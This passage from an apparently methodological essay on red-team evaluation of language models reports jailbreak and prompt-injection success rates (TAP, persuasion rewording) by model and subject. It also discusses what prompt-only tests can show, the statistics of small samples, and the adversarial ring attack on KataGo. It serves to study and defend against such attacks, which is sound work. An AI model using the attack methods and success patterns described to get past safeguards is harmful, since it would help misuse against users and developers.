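| One persuasive rewording, answered prompts only | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |
| TAP, answered prompts only | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |

Static attacks have almost stopped working on the two models tested against them, but adaptive attacks still succeed often enough to matter for a service with millions of users. TAP searched only three steps deep, and about half of its apparent successes on Fable 5 came at the first step, so it needed little effort.

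Much of Fable 5's clear lead over Opus 4.8 in robustness to TAP comes from not answering. Across TAP and the persuasion attack, Fable 5 replied to 56.1% of prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When both models answered, TAP succeeded about equally often against each. Blocking a harmful request is a valid defence, but nobody can tell how much less useful the blocking makes the model without also measuring its reply rate on harmless requests.

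Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, especially against persuasion. This comparison is less certain because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by a similar factor, but TAP's rose much less than persuasion's. However, persuasion rewords a request only once, so its success depends entirely on how well the attacker writes. TAP can recover from a poor first attempt, so a better writer could matter more for persuasion. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show whether the change of attacker explains the difference.

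Success rates also vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. With TAP and persuasion combined, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 8.19% of the time overall but 45.6% of the time when the request was for help with psychological manipulation. On cybersecurity requests, the rate was 1.17% for Fable 5.1 and 9.24% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This doesn't contradict Franco's results, which count any reply that enough judges consider harmful, regardless of severity. Franco's tests also left out protections that a company might add around a deployed model, such as its own system prompt and output filters. But a more persistent attacker would probably succeed more often than Franco's short searches did.

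Resistance to prompt injection has improved more consistently. In the Gray Swan tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both did better than their predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. But as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. Developers therefore need to test separately for attacks by third parties and misuse by users.

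## What can be concluded when adversarial training was left out

An evaluator who changes only the prompt learns how one set of weights behaves with that prompt. This doesn't provide enough evidence to judge how the model could behave after further training, how it compares with other models or whether it is safe to use.

### Which claims the test supports

| Claim | Supported? | Why, or what it would take |
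|---|---|---|
| This model, with this prompt, failed under this attack | Yes | One success that someone has checked is enough |
| This prompt was not enough to stop the attack | Yes | The same success shows it |
| This prompt made the attack less successful | Sometimes | Takes a matching run without the prompt, and enough cases |
| No prompt would be enough | No | The evaluator tried only a few |
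| The model cannot be made robust | No | Nobody changed the weights |
| Prompting does as well as adversarial training | No | Takes both defences on the same model, under attacks adapted to each |
| Model A would still beat model B after adversarial training of both | No | Takes training both |
| The model is safe to deploy | No | Takes tests of the whole product in its actual use |

Successful attacks are better evidence than failed ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) explains that an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case for an input, because the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst one found. An upper bound requires a certificate, a proof that no allowed input can do more damage. Certificates are rarely practical for large language models, so most tests give only the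 lower bound, which can be far below the true worst case if the attack is weak.

A prompt-only test cannot show that a model can't be made robust, because it examines only one of the many sets of weights that training could produce. Adversarial training with MixAT, for example, cut the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded against Qwen2.5 32B from 100% to 7.5%, a drop that could not have been predicted by testing prompts on the original model.

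Comparisons between prompting and training have had mixed results. In the Gemini calendar test, a written warning protected the agent far better than adversarial fine-tuning did. On Llama 3.3 70B, neither approach withstood an adaptive search. An evaluator who has tested only prompts therefore can't assume that training would have done better or worse.

Adversarial training can change how models rank in robustness. Fu and Wang measured how often GCG succeeded against six models before and after CAT. Llama 2 was the second most robust before training, with a success rate of 41.0%, and the least robust afterwards, with 23.6%. Mistral moved from fifth place to second as its rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.03, so the ranking before training did not predict the ranking after it. For PAIR, the correlation was 0.31. Six models are too few for a precise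 estimate, and Mistral's gain came with a collapse in the quality of its ordinary answers. Still, the results show that a model that is more robust than another before training can be less robust afterwards.

Even a ranking of the models as they stand can depend on how their replies are judged. In Niloy and Rahaman's tests, a rule that searched for refusal phrases gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model that judged the same replies gave rates of 17.2% and 18.4%. Niloy and Rahaman concluded that the rule had caused the wide gap between the two models, and made no claim about the models' safety training.

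Models can also appear to differ in robustness when only their developers' policies differ. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. If a model reproduces such text without any attack, its doing so under attack does not mean that the attack overcame a protection.

Testing an adversarially trained version of a model alongside the others would not show that the model is safe to deploy. Meta-SecAlign had adversarial training and still failed almost every time under adaptive attack. Safety in deployment also depends on what the product can do, who can access it and what other safeguards it has.

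### What 12 successes in 40 attacks show

Suppose an evaluator adds a warning to an agent's prompt and runs one injection attack on 40 tasks. The attack succeeds on 12 of them, or 30%. Another 40 tasks of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different the underlying rate could be. The Wilson interval works well for small samples, and Howe and colleagues use it for their chat models. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ cases, its two ends are

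$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here that gives $(0.348 \pm 0.150)/1.096$, or about 18% to 45%.

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives 16% to 44%, which is close to the Wilson interval. But if no attack had succeeded in the 40 tasks, the textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the attack certainly never works. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 9%.

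The attack succeeded on 12 of 40 tasks, so the evaluator can conclude that the warning did not stop it and that the attack works on a substantial minority of similar tasks. A true success rate of 10%, or one above 50%, would be unlikely to produce this result. But 40 tasks are too few to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 40%.

An attacker who can choose among several methods can always use this one, so the best available attack should succeed at least about 18% of the time (the lower end of the interval) on such tasks. The upper end, 45%, applies only to this attack, and a better one could succeed every time.

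All of this assumes that the 40 tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. If they are ten wordings each of four tasks, the sample is closer to four cases than to 40. Adding cases narrows the interval slowly. With 120 successes in 400 cases, it still runs from about 26% to 35%.

The 30% doesn't show whether the warning helped, since the rate without it could also have been 30%. Even with a matching run, small samples often can't show whether a change made a difference. In Niloy and Rahaman's test on Mistral, 10 of 20 jailbreaks succeeded with the original requests and 12 of 20 when the requests were reworded before the model read them. They say this difference is too small to support a strong claim, and a two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.5.

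### The developer may have trained the model already

"No adversarial training" means that the evaluator added none. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their agents on prompt injections, so a commercial model with a plain prompt already has some defence. "No defence added by us" would be a more accurate name for that condition.

Wang, Hu and colleagues compared ChatGPT with nine other models on six collections of altered or misleading text, and ChatGPT had the lowest attack success rate on all six. Two older OpenAI models that they list at the same size did worse on every collection, so size alone doesn't explain the lead. OpenAI had not published the details of ChatGPT's training, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it included similar attacks.

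ChatGPT may have been trained on the adversarial test sets, which date from 2020 and 2021. In another part of the study, Wang, Hu and colleagues left out datasets from before 2022 to avoid this problem. Their results support the claim that the version of ChatGPT OpenAI offered in early 2023 did best on these texts, but they don't show that a large model becomes robust without training on attacks.

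Howe and colleagues found that greater size protected the chat versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, more reliably than it protected their own classifiers. They think the developer's safety training explains the difference, because larger models learn more from the same number of examples. Someone who tested only the chat versions might have attributed the protection to size alone.

Earlier training can also make a prompt seem more or less effective than it would be on a model without that training, as in the image experiments with LLaVA. An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by reading the developer's system card, asking which kinds of attack the training covered, and writing new attacks that the developer can't have used.

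### What happened when Go programs got the training

Guesses about the effect of untested adversarial training can be very wrong. In one case, researchers attacked a program that plays Go, others predicted how adversarial training would affect it, and the training was then carried out. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and try to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, normally beats the best human players easily. It learned by playing against itself, and it searches possible continuations before each move.

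Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could play against a frozen copy of KataGo and see what KataGo would do in any position, but it couldn't see the weights. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. The researchers added a fixed rule against such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

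The researchers trained the attacker again, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. This attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched far enough to be well beyond human level. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the attack from its games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

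Adversarial training seemed the obvious remedy. The host of *Exploitable by Default*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said people's first response would be to add such games to the training data. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer from 2023, left open whether KataGo might have just one or two bugs that training could fix, or whether there might always be another exploit to find. In a comment on the explainer, KataGo's developer, David Wu, reported that after two months of such training KataGo judged many ring positions dramatically better and was still improving.

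Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which Wu had trained with a small share of practice games starting from ring positions. They also ran their own adversarial training, in which KataGo and the attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The table combines their results with those of the earlier study and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. More search makes KataGo stronger, so rows with different amounts of search are not directly comparable.

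| KataGo's training against the attack | Attacker | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 4,096 | 97 |
| Ring positions, to May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0 |
| Ring positions, to May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47 |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65 |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27 |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | New trick without rings | 512 | 91 |
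| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4 |

The optimists were right that a modest amount of training would stop the original attack, which then won none of 50 games, but they were wrong about attackers that could train again. A new attacker won 81% of games with less than 5% of the compute that went into the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks still used rings, with shapes that look only slightly different to a human player. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

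Adversarial training did help KataGo, so concluding from the 97% that it would achieve nothing would also have been wrong. After nine rounds, the new attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps, and Tseng and colleagues found that the defences raised the compute an attacker needs. The last attacker from the rounds won far more often at a higher search setting, but it had used about a quarter of the defended program's training compute.

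These results don't show that a robust Go program is impossible. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, so a faster attack method would allow much broader training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues think a robust program will probably need significant design changes, but the experiments don't establish either prediction.

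The experiments also tested an explanation for why KataGo misjudged rings. Wu suspected its convolutional network, which passes information only between neighbouring points and might count the same free points repeatedly as it goes round a ring. He was more than 70% confident that this design, combined with too few rings in the training data, was the main reason. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which doesn't have this restriction, and a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it fitted the original failures well.

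Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, argued in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in July 2024 that if researchers can't fix the problem in a game as simple as Go, there is "little prospect of patching similar issues like jailbreaks in ChatGPT" in the near term. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since a Go attacker can only make legal moves and KataGo is far better at Go than chatbots were at most tasks.

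But Go is harder to defend in other ways. KataGo has to make a move, whereas a chatbot can refuse to answer. The original ring attacker also trained for more than 2,200 GPU-days against frozen copies of KataGo, but a company can update its model or ban a user. Gleave suggested on the podcast that several imperfect safeguards together could make a system hard to exploit. Results from 2026 fit a weaker version of his prediction, since developers had patched much of the problem but not all of it. Static disguises had almost stopped working on the Claude models that Franco tested, but TAP still succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests.

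### Cheaper substitutes for a full training arm

An evaluator who can't train the model under test can still collect some evidence about training. Which substitute for training is worth using depends on the claim they want to make.

One option is to run continuous adversarial training on a small open model, with low-rank updates such as LoRA so that it fits on one GPU. CAT takes under an hour for 7 billion parameters. The evaluator can then test four versions of the small model: with and without the training, and with and without the prompt. If $r(\theta, c)$ is the attack success rate with weights $\theta$ and prompt $c$, $\theta'$ stands for the adversarially trained weights and $\varnothing$ for no added prompt, then

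$$\big[r(\theta,\varnothing)-r(\theta,c)\big]-\big[r(\theta',\varnothing)-r(\theta',c)\big]$$

is the difference between what the prompt achieves before training and what it achieves afterwards. For the Gemini warning against TAP, it is (100 − 10.8) − (94.6 − 6.2) = 0.8 percentage points, so the warning helped about equally on both models. (Those two models differ in more than adversarial training, which a small open model would avoid.) A fifth version, trained in the same way but without attacks, would show how much of the gain comes from the attacks themselves.

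Estimating this difference takes many cases because it combines four uncertain rates. If each rate is near 30% and the samples are independent, 40 cases per version give a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 320 cases per version.

The small-model experiment can show that training fixes failures which a prompt doesn't, at least on that model, and how much training increases refusals. It can also reveal a faulty test, for instance if a defence that works elsewhere seems to do nothing. Its figures can't be applied to a larger or closed model. Results can differ even between two small models: in one test, CAT cut PAIR's success on Zephyr from 87.5% to 10% but left it unchanged on Phi-3-Mini.

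A scaling curve, which plots attack success for several sizes of the same model, can show whether larger models are already harder to attack, and so whether a weakness might fade with size. Howe and colleagues warn that tests with fixed compute and only a few model sizes support limited conclusions, because the success rate could change drastically with a larger model or with more compute for the attacker or defender.

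Models compared to measure the effect of size should differ in little else, but Niloy and Rahaman's seven models come from five developers. The correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, with a p-value of 0.12, and they list among their contributions that they "show that model size does not predict adversarial robustness". Seven models are too few to show that, because an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to 0.22, which includes a strong benefit from size as well as a slight harm. The claim in their abstract, that size is not a significant predictor, is more accurate.

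Selection can also distort a curve within one model family. Howe and colleagues counted attacks only on harmful questions that a chat model had refused beforehand. This is a sensible way to separate weak robustness from weak safety training, but the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused 56% of the questions and the largest refused 98%, so the two models were attacked on different sets of questions.

A curve of robustness against model size measured without adversarial training cannot replace one measured with it. Size helped Howe and colleagues' classifiers much more clearly after adversarial training than before, so an evaluator who had only the curve from before training would have underestimated how much larger models gain from it.

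With a company's fine-tuning service, an evaluator can test a model closer to the product. The evaluator can upload successful attacks paired with good replies and then attack the fine-tuned model. If new attacks succeed less often and the model is no less useful, the evaluator has shown that more training can make the model more robust. If new attacks succeed at least as often as before, the cause could be the service's settings, the small number of examples or the lack of an inner attack that adapts as the weights change, so the evaluator could conclude little about what the developer could achieve with full access.

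Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing safeguards. The host of *Exploitable by Default* suspected that companies sometimes accidentally remove refusals when they fine-tune open chat models for a more natural style. The evaluator therefore needs a comparison version fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary examples, without attacks. Otherwise, damage from fine-tuning could hide a benefit from the attacked examples.

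The developer's own before-and-after figures require no extra testing by the evaluator, and they describe the real product with the developer's full training. They can support a claim that a new release resists certain attacks better than the old one, but they can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because releases differ in other ways too. A far more useful figure would compare two versions trained from the same checkpoint, one with the attacks and one without, each tested under attacks adapted to it. If the developer published this comparison, with the number of cases and the effect on ordinary tasks, it would supply the adversarial training results missing from the evaluation.

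### Should evaluators test only what is shipped?

One could object that none of this is an evaluator's job. Users meet the product that the company released, so a version that an evaluator fine-tuned in a laboratory doesn't protect them. Working on that version also takes time away from attacking the real system. An amateur attempt at adversarial training might also fail for reasons that don't apply to the developer, which would give a misleading impression of what is possible.

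An evaluation can leave out adversarial training if its purpose is to inform a decision about a particular product. A hospital choosing between two assistants, for example, needs to know how each one behaves now, with its actual filters and permissions. Adding adversarially trained models to the comparison would hardly help the hospital choose.

Schwinn and colleagues criticise academic work that values record attack results against closed models over reproducible experiments on open ones. Those priorities are poorly suited to research on which defences work. A company can change a closed model at any time, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the test or find out why a defence failed. With an open model, they can rerun the same attack on the same weights, then change one part of the training and see how the result changes. Schwinn and colleagues don't expect every study to cover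 the whole problem, and they recommend smaller questions with measurable answers.

The two kinds of work are therefore compatible, as long as each claims only what its evidence supports. A test of a released product can establish that the product fails, but that test alone can't justify recommending prompting over training or calling the failure permanent, because both claims depend on how well the possible remedies work.

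### Wording the conclusion and the limitations

Here is an invented conclusion for the test with 12 successes in 40, with several of the mistakes above:

> Model A remains highly vulnerable to prompt injection even with a strong safety prompt, which shows that current language models cannot be made robust. Because adversarial training is too expensive, careful prompting remains the best defence.

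The test covered one model, one prompt and one attack, so it can't support a statement about current language models. Nobody trained anything, so "cannot be made robust" has no evidence behind it. The last sentence recommends prompting over a method that the evaluator didn't try, straight after reporting that the prompt failed. The claim about expense is also out of date for small open models. A version that the evidence supports would read:

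> With our warning in the system prompt, the attack succeeded on 12 of 40 tasks against Model A (30%, 95% Wilson interval 18% to 45%). This warning is not enough to stop this attack. We did not test whether a different prompt or further training would stop it.

Limitations sections often have the opposite fault and are too vague to correct anything. This one is also invented:

> We tested only a limited number of models and prompts, and we lacked the resources to study adversarial training. Future work should explore additional defences.

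A reader can't tell from this which conclusions the missing work affects. "Resource constraints" could mean that the evaluator had no GPU, no access to the weights or no time, and each of those calls for a different next step. A useful paragraph names what the evaluator left out, gives the actual reason and says which claims it rules out:

We changed only the prompt, not any model's weights. The developer does not release Model A's weights, and we did not use its fine-tuning service. Our results therefore do not show how robust Model A would be after further adversarial training, how our prompt compares with such training, or whether Model A would keep its lead over Model B if both received it. The developer says it trains Model A on prompt injections but has not published them, so some of our attacks may resemble its training data. Our baseline is the model as released, with no added defence.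 The attacker knew our prompt and had 20 attempts per task. No people took part, and a more persistent attacker would probably succeed more often. We did not measure how often the warning makes Model A refuse harmless requests, so we do not recommend deploying the warning on the basis of this test.

An evaluator who had the weights but too little compute, for example, should report how many GPU-hours were available and how many the chosen training method needs, so that readers can judge whether a smaller model or a less demanding method would have been possible. Niloy and Rahaman describe their study's limits with this kind of precision. They state that they tested the self-reminder on only two models and so can't say whether it works across model families, and that they ran each prompt once without a fixed random seed, so a repeat may give different replies.
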